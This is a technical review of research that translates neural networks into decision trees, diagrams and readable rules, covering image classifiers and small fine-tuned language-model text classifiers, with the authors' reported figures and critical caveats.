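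On the training and test data, the trees and networks gave the same outputs up to rounding error. Some trees contained only one linear function, which suggests that their networks were more complex than the data required. Most of the networks that Monke and colleagues analyzed further had 12 hidden neurons, and the largest had 96.

Monke and colleagues also used the trees to check LIME, SHAP and BreakDown, three methods that estimate how much each feature contributes to an output. If a network and a tree compute the same function, each method should give both the same scores. On several classification tasks, however, the scores differed by more than 200% of their average size. Monke and colleagues conclude that the scores depend on how a model is implemented.

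Another possible explanation is that the trees were incomplete. All three methods run the model on artificial inputs, made for instance by combining features from different data points. Some of these inputs may require branches that RENTT never built, so the network and the tree may have given different outputs for some of the inputs that determined the scores. A tree that covers every possible input would rule this out.

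### Diagrams for most decisions

In *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, Brassart and Simon train a network so that most of its decisions come from parts small enough to compile, instead of compiling a finished network. They first measured how compilation time grows with the number of inputs, using step networks with a single hidden layer of ten neurons. The average time was 0.18 seconds for 10 inputs, 3.5 seconds for 15, 102.5 seconds for 20 and 2,693 seconds (45 minutes) for 25. Going from 20 to 25 inputs made compilation 26 times slower. If every five additional inputs had the same effect, a network with 50 inputs would take about a thousand years to compile.

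Their system combines a large network with one or more small ones, which they call approximation networks. Each answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, and the system outputs the largest answer:

y = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, x_large)

The system outputs yes if any small network does, and that network's OBDD can be used to explain the decision. If all the small networks output no, the system uses the large network's output and can flag the case for a person to check. Because the large network cannot correct a small network's wrong yes, training penalizes the small networks more for a wrong yes than for a wrong no.

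Some guarantees about a small network carry over to the whole system. Suppose a diagram shows that a small network's answer never depends on gender. If this network approves an applicant, it would also approve an otherwise identical applicant of another gender, and so would the whole system. This guarantee doesn't cover applicants whom only the large network approves.

Brassart and Simon tested the system on four datasets, including the COMPAS data about rearrests and Adult, a set of census records. With one small network, the system covered 75% of positive decisions on COMPAS and 94% on Adult. With three, it covered 87% and 97%. They also compared F1-scores, which combine the share of positive cases found with the share of positive answers that are correct. The system with three small networks scored 0.65 on COMPAS, the same as an ordinary network, and slightly lower than the ordinary network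 on the other three datasets. The largest difference was on a dataset about Titanic passengers, where the system scored 0.77 and the ordinary network scored 0.80.

The paper's summary mentions formally analyzing over 94% of decisions, but that figure covers only positive decisions on the dataset with the best result. The diagram shows why a small network gives a positive answer, but the answer can still be wrong. Brassart and Simon report false-positive rates of 15% to 32% for systems with one small network. They don't report diagram sizes or compilation times for the four datasets. Adult has 113 yes-or-no features, more than four times as many as the largest network in their timing experiment, so it is unclear whether they could compile the small networks for it.

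### How much space sharing saves

Chakraborty and colleagues compared diagrams with trees on 25 control policies to find out how much space diagrams save by sharing nodes. A control policy here is a table that specifies what an automatic controller should do in each state. For each table, they fitted a tree that reproduces it exactly, converted the tree into an ordered diagram, and tried to shrink the diagram. They measured size by counting only tests, because counting every leaf would have put the trees at a disadvantage.

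The final diagram was smaller than the tree for eight policies, the same size for eight and larger for nine. It was 16% smaller on average (geometric mean), but most of that difference comes from one policy, a controller called 10rooms, for which the tree had 8,648 tests and the diagram had 344. Without 10rooms, the diagram was 4% smaller on average.

| Policy | Tests in tree | Tests in diagram | Nodes with several parents |
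|---|---|---|---|
| 10rooms | 8,648 | 344 | 211 |
| traffic_30m | 6,286 | 2,350 | 1,538 |
| pnueli-zuck.5 | 85,685 | 72,192 | 26,941 |
| cdrive.10 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |
| exploding-blocksworld.5 | 2,490 | 3,635 | 1,346 |

Testing everything in a fixed order can make a diagram larger than a tree unless enough of its nodes are shared. For pnueli-zuck.5, the first ordered diagram had 1.3 million tests, 15 times as many as the tree. A better order reduced this to about 496,000, and deleting impossible paths reduced it to about 73,000. Sharing becomes more common in some larger problems. In policies for a protocol that coordinates several computer processes, the small diagrams had no shared nodes, but the diagram for 17 processes shared over 80% of its 34,572 nodes.

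The choice of tests affected size more than sharing did. Ordinary OBDDs represent a number such as a temperature by its binary digits, so they may need several tests to check whether it is at most 19. Trees that make such a comparison in one test were 73% smaller on average than these OBDDs, and diagrams that do the same were 77% smaller.

Diagrams can also be learned directly from labeled data. In *Optimizing Binary Decision Diagrams with MaxSAT for Classification*, Hu, Huguet and Siala (2022) note that a tree may contain several copies of the same subtree, each of which has to be learned from only part of the data. Their method chooses a few features, an order for them, and a label for every combination of their values (32 combinations for five features). A solver looks for the choice that classifies the most training examples correctly, and merging identical parts then gives the diagram.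 Hu and colleagues report that their classifiers are smaller than those of competing methods, but in their introductory example the tree and the diagram both have two tests, and the diagram has only one fewer leaf.

Both groups get part of their size reduction from inputs that never occur. When no training example has a certain combination of values, Hu and colleagues give that combination whichever label allows more merging. Chakraborty and colleagues do the same for states missing from the controller's table, which reduced the diagram for cdrive.10 from 3,828 tests to 1,200. An exact translation of a neural network cannot do this, because the network has a definite output for every input, even an image of static.

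## Experiments that fit trees to the features of image networks

Exact translation can fail on fully connected networks with only a few dozen inputs, and a single layer of a network for photographs can have thousands of neurons. For networks of this size, researchers fit a tree to examples and measure how often it is right. Hada and colleagues keep the layers F that compute the features and replace only the remaining layers g with a tree.

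Fitting a tree is awkward because gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, does not work on it. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the loss, a measure of error, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. In a tree, a tiny change to a test almost never sends an example down a different branch. The labels and the loss stay the same, so the gradient is zero and does not show how to change the tests to reduce the error.

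### Soft trees

Frosst and Hinton avoid the zero gradient by replacing each yes-or-no test with a probability. At a node with weights w and a constant b, an input x takes the right-hand branch with probability

p = σ(β(w·x + b))

where σ is the sigmoid function and β determines how sharply p rises from 0 to 1. A small change in the weights now changes p slightly, so gradient descent can adjust all the nodes at once. Training still tended to get stuck when a node sent almost everything to one side. Frosst and Hinton therefore added a penalty for uneven use of the two branches, which they halved at each level down the tree.

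They also trained trees to predict the outcome of a Connect Four game from the board position. As with handwritten digits, adding a network's predictions to the correct labels raised the tree's accuracy, from 78.63% to 80.60%.

An input reaches every leaf of a soft tree with some probability. Averaging the outputs of all the leaves makes the tree slightly more accurate, but explaining the result then involves all 255 test nodes of a tree of depth 8. Frosst and Hinton therefore report accuracies for the version that uses only the most likely leaf.

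Even this version can select a different leaf from an ordinary "hard" tree with the same weights. Suppose the root sends an input to the right with probability 0.55, and the next node on that side sends it to each of two leaves with probability 0.5. Each of these leaves then has a probability of 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275. If the node on the left sends the input to one of its leaves with probability 0.9, that leaf has a probability of 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 and is the likeliest. A hard tree would go right at the root and never reach that leaf.

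Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán write that replacing the sigmoids with step functions lowers accuracy considerably, and that fitting a hard tree directly gives better results. *NBDT* (2020), which trains image networks to classify with a tree of classes, reports accuracy for both hard and soft decisions. With ten classes, hard decisions were right 94.50% of the time and soft ones 94.82%. The gap was wider on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, with hard decisions right 61.60% of the time and soft ones 63.77%.

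Developers can make the sigmoids gradually sharper during training, but *Learning Accurate Decision Trees with Bandit Feedback via Quantized Gradient Descent* (2021) points out that this still does not produce a hard tree, and that the final conversion can greatly reduce accuracy. Its method uses hard tests to compute the tree's output and smooth ones to compute the gradient.

### Trees on on/off codes

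Another approach is to use a standard tree-fitting program and simplify the features instead. In *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs*, Mouton and Davel (2022) trained fully connected ReLU networks with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons each on the MNIST digits. For each of the 55,000 training images, they recorded which neurons in each layer were on (had an output above zero), giving a code of 100 yes-or-no values per layer. They labeled each distinct code with the most common digit among the images that produced it. They fitted a separate tree to each layer's codes with CART, a standard greedy algorithm that tests one feature at a time.

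The figures below are averages over three networks that they trained from different random starting weights.

| Hidden layer | Distinct codes | Tests in tree | Accuracy of tree on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.60% |
| 2 | 52,265 | 1,341 | 95.67% |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.47% |
| 4 | 5,236 | 33 | 97.77% |
| 6 | 342 | 10 | 97.84% |
| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.81% |

In the first layer, almost every image has its own code. By the tenth layer, 55,000 images share 196 codes, and the tree has nine tests, the fewest that can separate ten digits. Networks of this width were right on about 98% of new images, so recording only whether each neuron is on loses almost no accuracy in the later layers. But the nine-test tree describes only the end of the computation, after the earlier layers have mostly separated the digits.

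The codes worked less well in narrower networks. In the fifth layer of a network with only 20 neurons per layer, four oddly written 5s had the same code as 3,221 images of a 3, so no tree that tests only these codes can tell those 5s from the 3s.

### Tree Alternating Optimization

Tree Alternating Optimization, or TAO, fits hard oblique trees without needing a gradient for the whole tree. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali, in *Alternating Optimization of Decision Trees, with Application to Learning Sparse Oblique Trees*, introduced it in 2018 for trees that test raw data. Hada and colleagues apply it to the features of networks. It looks for a tree T that minimizes

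Σₙ L(yₙ, T(zₙ)) + λ Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖₁

The first sum is the loss over all training examples, where zₙ is the list of features of example n and yₙ is its label. In the simplest case, L is 1 if the tree gives the wrong label and 0 otherwise. The second sum adds up the absolute values of all the weights at every test node i. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty on this sum. Penalizing absolute values makes many weights exactly zero instead of just small, so a higher λ gives a sparser tree.

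The program starts with a complete tree of a chosen depth and random weights. It keeps this shape fixed and improves the tree one level at a time, from the leaves up to the root. It labels each leaf with the most common class among the examples that reach it.

At a test node, the program keeps the rest of the tree fixed and checks which label each example would get from each branch. Suppose 1,000 examples reach the node. Both branches give the correct label for 550 of them and neither does for 50, so the test doesn't affect whether these 600 are labeled correctly. Of the remaining 400, 250 get the correct label only from the left branch and 150 only from the right. The node has to separate these two groups with a weighted sum, which is an ordinary two-class classification problem. Finding the weighted sum with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so the program uses logistic regression, a standard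 approximate method, and includes the penalty on the weights.

Nodes on the same level receive different examples, so the program can improve them in parallel. After reaching the root, it starts again from the leaves, because changes higher up have altered which examples reach them. If the penalty reduces all the weights at a node to zero, the node sends every example to the same side. At the end, the program makes the tree smaller by deleting such nodes and the branches that no example reaches.

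If the program accepts only changes that improve a node, the total loss plus penalty never rises. The program stops when it can't lower this total by changing any one set of nodes while keeping the others fixed, although a better tree may still exist.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali show how much revising a greedy algorithm's choices can improve a tree. A greedily built oblique tree on the pixels of MNIST digits had 410 tests and an error of 11.03%. Running TAO on that tree reduced the number of tests to 230 and the error to 5.66%. A higher penalty reduced the number of tests to 37 with almost the same error, and the sparsest tree they show had 16 tests and an error of 10.19%.

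### Trees for VGG16

Hada and colleagues adapted VGG16 to recognize 16 classes of objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. For each class, they used 1,000 training images and 200 test images of 64 × 64 pixels. They cut the network after its last convolution layer, which outputs 8,192 features. The three layers that the tree replaces have about 50 million weights.

They fitted the trees to the correct labels rather than to the network's outputs. This makes little difference on the training images, because the network misclassifies 0.2% of them, or about 32 of 16,000. For each value of λ, they started with a tree of 63 tests and ran TAO for 40 passes. They also fitted a CART tree and a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the highest sum.

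| Classifier on the 8,192 features | Nodes | Features used | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16's own last layers | – | 8,192 | 0.2% | 6.79% |
| Sparse oblique tree, λ = 0.01 | 51 | 4,423 | 0% | 7.62% |
| Sparse oblique tree, λ = 1 | 39 | 1,366 | 0% | 7.90% |
| Sparse oblique tree, λ = 33 | 31 | 408 | 1.79% | 9.56% |
| Greedy tree (CART) | 1,381 | 619 | 1.97% | 21.2% |
| Linear classifier | – | 8,192 | 0.52% | 8.04% |

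On the 3,200 test images, the 39-node tree makes about 36 more mistakes than the network, and the 31-node tree makes about 89 more. The greedy tree makes about 460 more, although it has 35 times as many nodes as the 39-node tree. Hada and colleagues report that the 39-node tree and the network give the same label to almost all test images, which similar error rates alone would not guarantee.

The 31-node tree has 15 tests and 16 leaves, one for each class, so no tree that can output all 16 classes is smaller. But its tests are not simple, because together they use 408 features and so average at least 27 nonzero weights each. For the 39-node tree, the average is at least 71.

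Unlike the other trees, the greedy tree tests single neurons and never revises its tests. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán separated the effects of these two differences using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small gray pictures of clothing in ten classes. On the features of a LeNet-5 network, a CART tree had 5,567 nodes and an error of 23.4%. A TAO tree that could test only one neuron at a time did little better, with 4,400 nodes and an error of 21.8%. When TAO could use sparse weighted sums, the tree had 23 nodes and an error of 11.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the weighted sums, although the experiment with digit pixels shows that they also need a good fitting method.

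On VGG16, the linear classifier uses a single weighted sum per class and makes only about 40 more mistakes than the network's own three layers. The classes are already almost linearly separable by the last convolution layer, so the tree replaces a part of the network that does little to separate them further. The 39-node tree's advantage over the linear classifier is therefore its sparsity rather than its accuracy. When Hada and colleagues made the linear classifier about as sparse as this tree, its error rose to 9.84%.

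The results for LeNet5 on MNIST digits are similar. The tree that Hada and colleagues chose for closer study has 27 nodes and an error of 1.67%. It does not use 295 of the 800 features. The network's error is only about one percentage point lower, at 0.61%, but this means the tree makes almost three times as many mistakes.

### Rotating the features

A sparse tree can work only if a few neurons contain the information that each test needs, which is why Hada and colleagues ran their control experiment with rotated features. For example, a rotation could replace two features a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Both original values are easy to recover, but a test that used only a now needs both new features. Hada and colleagues rotated all 8,192 features, so that each new one was a mixture of the old ones.

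With a low penalty, the tree on the rotated features had the same 7.9% error as before, but it used all 8,192 features. Raising the penalty over a wide range did not remove any. At λ = 45, the tree abruptly shrank to 335 features and its error rose to 11.3%.

The fairest comparison is with the tree that used 408 of the original features and had an error of 9.56%. The gap of 1.8 percentage points, or about 57 test images, is real but moderate. The difference is much clearer at low error rates. A tree on the original features could reach an error of 7.9% using only 17% of them, while a tree on the rotated features needed every one.

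Hada and colleagues conclude that the link between small groups of neurons and particular classes must come from the network's training, because its architecture would have allowed mixed features too. But the architecture may also play a part. Each ReLU acts on a single neuron and never outputs a negative number, while mixtures made by rotating the features generally include negative values, so the network could not have produced those mixtures at this layer.

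### Switching features off

To test whether the tree shows anything about the network itself, Hada and colleagues used it to choose which features to switch off, then observed the original network. The method relies on ReLU features never being negative. The constants in the trees' tests were also practically zero, so the branch depended only on the sign of the weighted sum.

Suppose a test computes 2a − b and sends the example to the right if the result is positive. For a = 3 and b = 4, the result is 2, so the example goes right. Setting a to 0 makes the result −b, so every example with a positive b goes left. In general, switching off all the features with positive weights sends everything left, and switching off those with negative weights sends everything right. Hada and colleagues also add a small amount to the features on the desired side in case they are all 0.

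Doing this for every test on the path to a leaf sends all images to that leaf. This takes about 200 of VGG16's 8,192 features, or about 40 of LeNet5's 800. For the tree, the outcome follows from arithmetic. For the network, nothing guarantees it, because its own last layers still compute the label. Hada and colleagues applied three kinds of changes to the network's features and checked the results on all training and test images:

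- To make VGG16 give every image the same label, they switched off the features that lead away from that label's leaf. This worked for each of the 16 classes.
- To stop the network from using a particular label, they blocked the way to its leaves. This generally worked, but some images kept the label.
- To turn one class into another, they chose pairs of classes that share a last test, such as fire engines and school buses. Most images changed as intended, but a few received a third label, and a few images from other classes changed too.

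These results appear as colored grids without percentages, so readers can judge the success rates only roughly. Features chosen from the sparse linear classifier instead could not be used to force the network to give all images the same label, for any of the 16 labels. Features chosen from the greedy tree also failed. A classifier with a low error rate is therefore not enough to identify neurons that control the network's output in this way.

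In another test, Hada and colleagues switched off the 83% of features that the 39-node tree does not use. The network's labels barely changed, so the other 17% are enough for the network too, at least for these 16 classes. They suggest that the unused neurons are either redundant or useful only for a few unusual images.

These tests are better evidence than matching error rates because they change the network and check a prediction made from the tree. They show that the chosen neurons strongly influence the label, but they don't show that the network combines them in the same order as the tree. Switching off 200 neurons may also produce combinations of activations that no photograph would.

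### Classes grouped by background

The 31-node tree appeared to group classes by their surroundings. One of its branches contains tiger cats, lions, white wolves, Siberian huskies and geese, which the photographs usually show on grass, snow or forest floor. The arrangement stayed the same over a wide range of λ, so it does not depend on a particular choice of penalty.

Background explains some of these groups better than others. Ships and killer whales have little in common except the sea, but the branch with airliners, warplanes, school buses, fire engines and sports cars could just as well reflect the straight edges and smooth surfaces of vehicles. Hada and colleagues describe this branch as man-made objects often found on roads, though that description doesn't fit warplanes well. Pasting the same object onto different backgrounds would help distinguish the two explanations, but they report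 no such experiment.

### Hybrids with control over each test

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025) treat the convolution layers and the tree together as a standalone classifier, which can replace the original network and runs faster. They fit the tree to the network's labels, whereas Hada and colleagues fit theirs to the correct labels. Their 23-node tree for Fashion-MNIST has 1,298 nonzero parameters, while the network layers it replaces have 59,134 and are only about one percentage point more accurate.

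They also change the penalty. With the original one, the test at the root usually has the most weights. All training examples pass through the root, so a small improvement there can correct many errors, but a weight costs the same as anywhere else in the tree. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán multiply the penalty at node i by Nᵢ^α, where Nᵢ is the number of examples that reach the node. Dividing by Nᵢ gives the quantity that the node minimizes per example:

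average loss + λ Nᵢ^(α−1) ‖wᵢ‖₁

With α = 0 (the original method), the penalty per example at a root with 60,000 examples is a tenth of the penalty at a node with 6,000. With α = 1, it is the same at every node, and with α above 1, it is highest at the root. If the penalty at the root is too high, the root loses all its weights and the tree collapses.

| λ | α | Weights at the root | Nonzero parameters in the tree | Test error |
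|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.25 | 341 | 1,701 | 13.0% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 253 | 1,606 | 12.4% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 122 | 1,298 | 11.7% |

Among these three trees, those with sparser roots were also sparser overall and slightly more accurate. Because λ also differs between the trees, the table does not isolate the effect of α.

The number of weights also indicates which distinctions are difficult. In the most accurate tree, separating sneakers from a group of bags takes 32 of the 400 neurons, but separating coats from shirts takes 193. Following a decision by hand is still laborious, because the four tests that lead to the sneaker leaf contain 445 weights in total.

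To find out which parts of an image a test depends on, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán use receptive fields. A neuron's receptive field is the patch of the image that can affect its activation, and is determined by the design of the convolution layers. For each pixel, they add up the sizes of the weights of all neurons whose receptive fields include it. The map shows that the test that separates trousers from T-shirts depends mostly on the area between the trouser legs. Another test, which separates ankle boots from dresses and bags, depends on the area around a shoe's tongue and laces.

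Such a map shows where the relevant neurons get their input, but not what pattern they respond to. It is also coarse, because each of these neurons in a standard LeNet-5 has a receptive field of 16 × 16 pixels, about a third of the area of a 28 × 28 image.

Only 359 of the 6,000 training images of bags reach the test that separates shoes from bags by the upper left corner, because the tree sends the others elsewhere. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán edited a picture of an oddly shaped bag without the usual corner, which both the network and the tree had labeled as a sneaker. After they added the corner, both gave the correct label. This confirms that the area matters for this picture, but it is a single example.

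The hybrid keeps the features from the original training. Gradient descent cannot adjust them through the tree, because the tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Fixed features suit someone who wants to understand the original network, since retraining would change the features under study. But someone who wants the best readable classifier might get a smaller or more accurate tree from other features. *Feature Learning for Interpretable, Performant Decision Trees* describes a system that alternates between learning sparse features and building a differentiable tree, whose tests are smooth enough for gradient descent.

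### Few classes and older networks

The TAO trees were fitted to network features for tasks with 10 or 16 classes. The standard ImageNet task has 1,000 classes, and a tree that can output all of them needs at least 999 tests. Even if every test were sparse, nobody could understand the whole tree, although a single path might still be short.

LeNet5 (1990s) and VGG16 (mid-2010s) have a clear boundary between the convolution layers and several fully connected layers, which makes it easy to decide where to cut. Residual networks, a later design, lack such a clear boundary and typically end in a single linear layer, so a tree in the same position would replace, and explain, even less of the computation. An earlier cut would replace more of it, but Mouton and Davel's trees had 9 tests at the last hidden layer and thousands at the first.

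Hada and colleagues trained only one network for each dataset, though they refitted the tree from five random starting points and got very similar results. A network trained from different starting weights could learn different features, which could lead to a different tree and different neurons to switch off. Mouton and Davel used three networks of each kind, and their trees varied little in size and accuracy, but they did not check whether the trees tested equivalent neurons.

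Even the sparsest of the accurate trees tests weighted sums of dozens of neurons whose meaning is mostly unknown. All the studies used images, except for Frosst and Hinton's smaller experiments with board positions and descriptions of letters. In slides from October 2025, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán say they plan to train the network and the tree together and to use sparse oblique trees to study language models.

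## Experiments that extract rules from language models

Developers often fine-tune a language model, or train it further on labeled examples, so that it sorts texts into classes such as spam and not spam. The model receives a text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an internal state for each token at every layer. Each state is a list of many numbers, and a single number often reflects several unrelated things. To extract a readable rule, researchers therefore first have to turn the states into features that can be named.

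### Reading words from inside the network

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, take the names from the model's own vocabulary. A language model normally predicts the next token by converting the state in its last layer into a score for every token it knows. Gao and colleagues apply the same conversion to earlier layers. Because states there are not yet in the right form, they first multiply the state h by a matrix J. This matrix estimates how a small change in that layer would change the last layer, on average over 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. The result is

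scores = U · Norm(J h)

where Norm and U are the model's usual final steps. They do this for every token of the text in each of the last ten of the model's 24 layers, and keep the three words with the highest scores each time. A word is active for a text if it is among the top three anywhere. Each word thus becomes a yes-or-no variable. They exclude words from the prompt and the names of the labels, such as "spam" and "toxic".

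To choose among thousands of words, they run the classifier on up to 2,400 texts and discard words that are active in fewer than 3% of them. They rank the others by

Δ(v) = |π₁(v) − π₀(v)|

where π₁ and π₀ are the shares of texts in which the word v is active, among the texts that the classifier labels 1 and 0. Suppose "cash" is active in 70% of the messages labeled spam and 10% of the others, so that Δ is 0.6. The rule "spam if 'cash' is active" then agrees with the classifier on 70% of the first group and 90% of the second, or 80% on average. In general this average is ½ + Δ/2, so the word with the largest gap makes the best one-variable rule if both classes count equally.

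The last step is to fit a rule over the top-ranked words to the classifier's own labels. One version is a logical formula with at most five variables. The other is a weighted score, which gives the label 1 if

b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₆c₁₆ > 0

where each c is 1 if its word is active and 0 otherwise. This is an oblique tree with one node. For the text "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the active words include "amazing", which the method reads at the token "soooo", as well as "bad" and "worse". The negative weights of the last two outweigh the positive weight of "amazing", and the rule gives the same negative label as the classifier.

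### Fidelity on six tasks

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with 0.8 billion parameters, separately for each of six two-label tasks. They measured fidelity on 300 new messages for the spam task and 600 new texts for each of the others. For comparison, they fitted weighted scores of the same size to words that occur in the text. All figures are percentages, and those after the first column are fidelity to the classifier.

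| Task | Classifier's accuracy | 1 variable | Formula, up to 5 variables | Score, 16 variables | Score, 16 literal words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 98.0 | 95.0 | 98.0 | 98.3 | 92.3 |
| Sentiment | 90.5 | 69.8 | 81.8 | 84.3 | 62.3 |
| Formality | 94.8 | 83.3 | 94.0 | 95.3 | 78.7 |
| Film reviews | 94.5 | 76.0 | 83.3 | 89.5 | 69.8 |
| Toxicity | 85.5 | 77.8 | 89.5 | 90.5 | 61.0 |
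| Sarcasm | 88.8 | 58.3 | 69.3 | 75.0 | 66.3 |
| Mean | 92.0 | 76.7 | 86.0 | 88.8 | 71.7 |

Gao and colleagues left the sarcasm task out of their comparison of rules with up to 32 variables because only 24 literal words were frequent enough to use. On the other five tasks, 16 internal variables gave a mean fidelity of 91.6%, about 19 points higher than 16 literal words. Even a single internal variable gave higher fidelity (80.4%) than 32 literal words (74.6%).

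Finding the smallest sufficient set of variables is NP-hard, but an exhaustive search is feasible for sets of one or two. The best pairs reached 82.1% on new texts, compared with 81.1% for the two top-ranked words, so the simple ranking is only slightly worse for pairs.

The comparison with literal words favors the internal variables because more than half of the network's layers go into producing each one. As in the hybrids of convolution layers and trees, the rule explains only what comes after those layers. The variables may also already contain the verdict, since "happy" and "bad" are close in meaning to the excluded labels "positive" and "negative". Gao and colleagues have some evidence against the simplest form of this concern. On sentiment, film reviews and toxicity, 16 variables from the earliest of the ten layers alone gave 83% to 89% fidelity. Reading the label directly at that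 layer from the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer, matched the final label only 55% to 60% of the time. However, the states of the text's own tokens could already hold a verdict that has not yet reached the end of the prompt.

The variables' names are also less informative than they look. On average, the printed word occurs in the text in only 9.8% of the cases where its variable is active. Rules that ignored the cases where the word occurs did just as well, with a fidelity of 88.6%. A reader who sees "hate" in a rule therefore does not know which texts will activate that variable. The matrix J makes the rules easier to read but does not make them better predictors. When Gao and colleagues left it out on four of the tasks, only 24 of the 64 selected variables had complete English words as names, and the rest were word fragments or words in other scripts, but the mean fidelity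 rose slightly, from 89.9% to 90.8%.

Results on tasks with more than two labels were weaker. On HateXplain, a collection of posts labeled for hate speech, fidelity was 66.0% for the weighted score and 65.3% for the literal words. On a task of sorting requests into seven types, the figures were 86.3% and 81.7%. The two-label results carried over to other models. Gao and colleagues tried four tasks on six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Phi families. Fidelity with 16 variables ranged from 77.3% to 95.3%, always at least 11.5 points above literal words. The largest of these models has about four billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

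### The classifier's mistakes

High fidelity is easy to reach when a classifier is usually right. A rule that always gave the correct label would agree with these six classifiers on 92.0% of texts on average, compared with 88.8% for the extracted rules. Imitating the classifier differs from solving the task only on the texts the classifier gets wrong.

The classifiers mislabeled 281 texts, and the 16-variable rules repeated 186 of these mistakes, or 66.2%. Rules on literal words repeated 50.9%. The counts imply that the 16-variable rules agreed with the classifiers on 90% of the correctly labeled texts, so their fidelity was 24 points lower on the mislabeled texts, which interest an analyst looking for faults most.

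In a control experiment, Gao and colleagues kept the same 16 variables but fitted the weights to the correct labels instead of the classifier's. Mean fidelity was 88.7%, almost the same as before, and the rules repeated 179 of the 281 mistakes. Much of the agreement therefore reflects the task, and fitting the weights to the classifier adds very little. The control rules still repeated more mistakes than the literal-word rules, probably because their variables come from inside the classifier, so any misleading signals in its early layers are passed on to the rules. The rules' information about this particular classifier thus seems to come mostly from the variables and hardly at all from how the rules combine them.

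### Deleting the words behind a signal

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the rules identify words that affect the classifier's output. For each text, they took the active variable with the largest effect on the rule's score and deleted the words where the method had read that variable. If the variable had counted toward "toxic", for example, they predicted that the deletion would shift the classifier's output away from "toxic". For comparison, they also deleted the same number of random words.

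In one toxic comment, the method assigned "hate" to the words "dark" and "shameless". Deleting them lowered the difference between the classifier's "toxic" and "non-toxic" scores from 7.00 to −6.13, which changed the label to "non-toxic". Deleting "won" and "best" instead did not change the label.

Most results were less clear. Averaged over the six tasks, the classifier moved in the predicted direction in 61% of cases after a targeted deletion and in 48% after a random one. The gap averaged 12.45 points and was statistically significant on every task, ranging from 6.7 points for sarcasm to 21.5 for toxicity. But the prediction failed in about four cases out of ten, even though it covered only the direction of the change, not the label. The test also excluded more than a third of the texts, such as those where no variable was active or where the deletion would have removed at least half of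 the words.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a deletion changes many internal signals at once, so the test can't isolate one variable. Hada and colleagues' experiments on image networks were more direct because they switched off features inside the network. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026) describes a way to build rules from such interventions in language models. The method switches off one neuron at a time and fits a logical rule that predicts the inputs for which this will flip the model's behavior. Each rule describes an effect produced by experiment, but it explains one neuron instead of a whole decision.

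### A second network that supplies the signals

The original classifier still has to run before anyone can read the variables used in the extracted rule. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a separate network with 33 million parameters to predict the 16 variables directly from the text, then applied the unchanged rule to its predictions.

| | Fidelity to the classifier | Texts with all 16 variables correct | Wrong variables per text |
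|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with the classifier's own variables | 88.8% | 100% | 0 |
| Reader trained on the variables only | 91.1% | 18.4% | 3.7 |
| Reader trained on the variables and the classifier's verdicts | 93.3% | 17.1% | 4.2 |

The final labels matched the classifier better when the variables were partly wrong, partly because many errors don't change the label. If the score is −2.3, errors that raise it by less than 2.3 leave the label the same. When the readers' predictions did change the score, they moved it toward the classifier's label in 86% of cases for the first reader and 91% for the second. On the twilight example, the first reader missed "amazing" but switched on seven extra negative words, which lowered the score from −2.3 to −8.8.

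The readers thus seem to have learned which label a text should get and to have filled in variables that fit it. The effect was strongest for sarcasm, where the second reader raised fidelity from 75.0% to 89.3% although it predicted the variables worse than on any other task. A person who read the list of active words would see a plausible reason for the label, but often not the signals that were active in the classifier. A network of the same size that predicted the label without using variables reached 92.8%. Using the rule to make the decision therefore did not reduce fidelity, but it did not guarantee that the stated reasons were the classifier's.

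### Rules for single features

A readable rule over unexplained signals leaves the signals to be explained. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, try to do this with more rules. They worked with GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and took their features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network trained to rewrite each state h as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large collection:

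h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each direction d is a feature, and z is its activation. For any given token, most of the z values are 0. Researchers usually work out what a feature means by looking at the texts that activate it most, which is slow and can be misleading.

Friedman and colleagues studied the features in the output of attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head gives each earlier token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs a weighted sum of the information it takes from those tokens. Whether an output feature becomes active depends on two quantities for each pair of input features. One is how strongly a feature of the current token draws attention to a feature of the earlier token. The other is how much that earlier feature raises or lowers the output feature. Both can be calculated from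 the parameters of the head and the SAEs.

If both are positive, the result is a skip-gram rule. For example, one feature becomes active at "then" if "If" occurred earlier, with any words in between. Because the attention weights add up to 1, a third token can also block a rule by drawing attention away from the other tokens. One feature is active at "com" after "://", as in a web address, unless "twitter" also occurs, because "twitter" receives more attention than "://" and contributes nothing to the feature. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule. They also found a few counting rules. For example, the activation of one feature tends to rise with the number of times "games" has occurred.

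Each output feature has about 600 million possible pairs of input features. Friedman and colleagues reduce these to 10,000 promising pairs, rank them, and predict that the output feature is active if any of the top-ranked pairs is present. They report that around 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well. Later layers need more rules, and the rules fit them less well.

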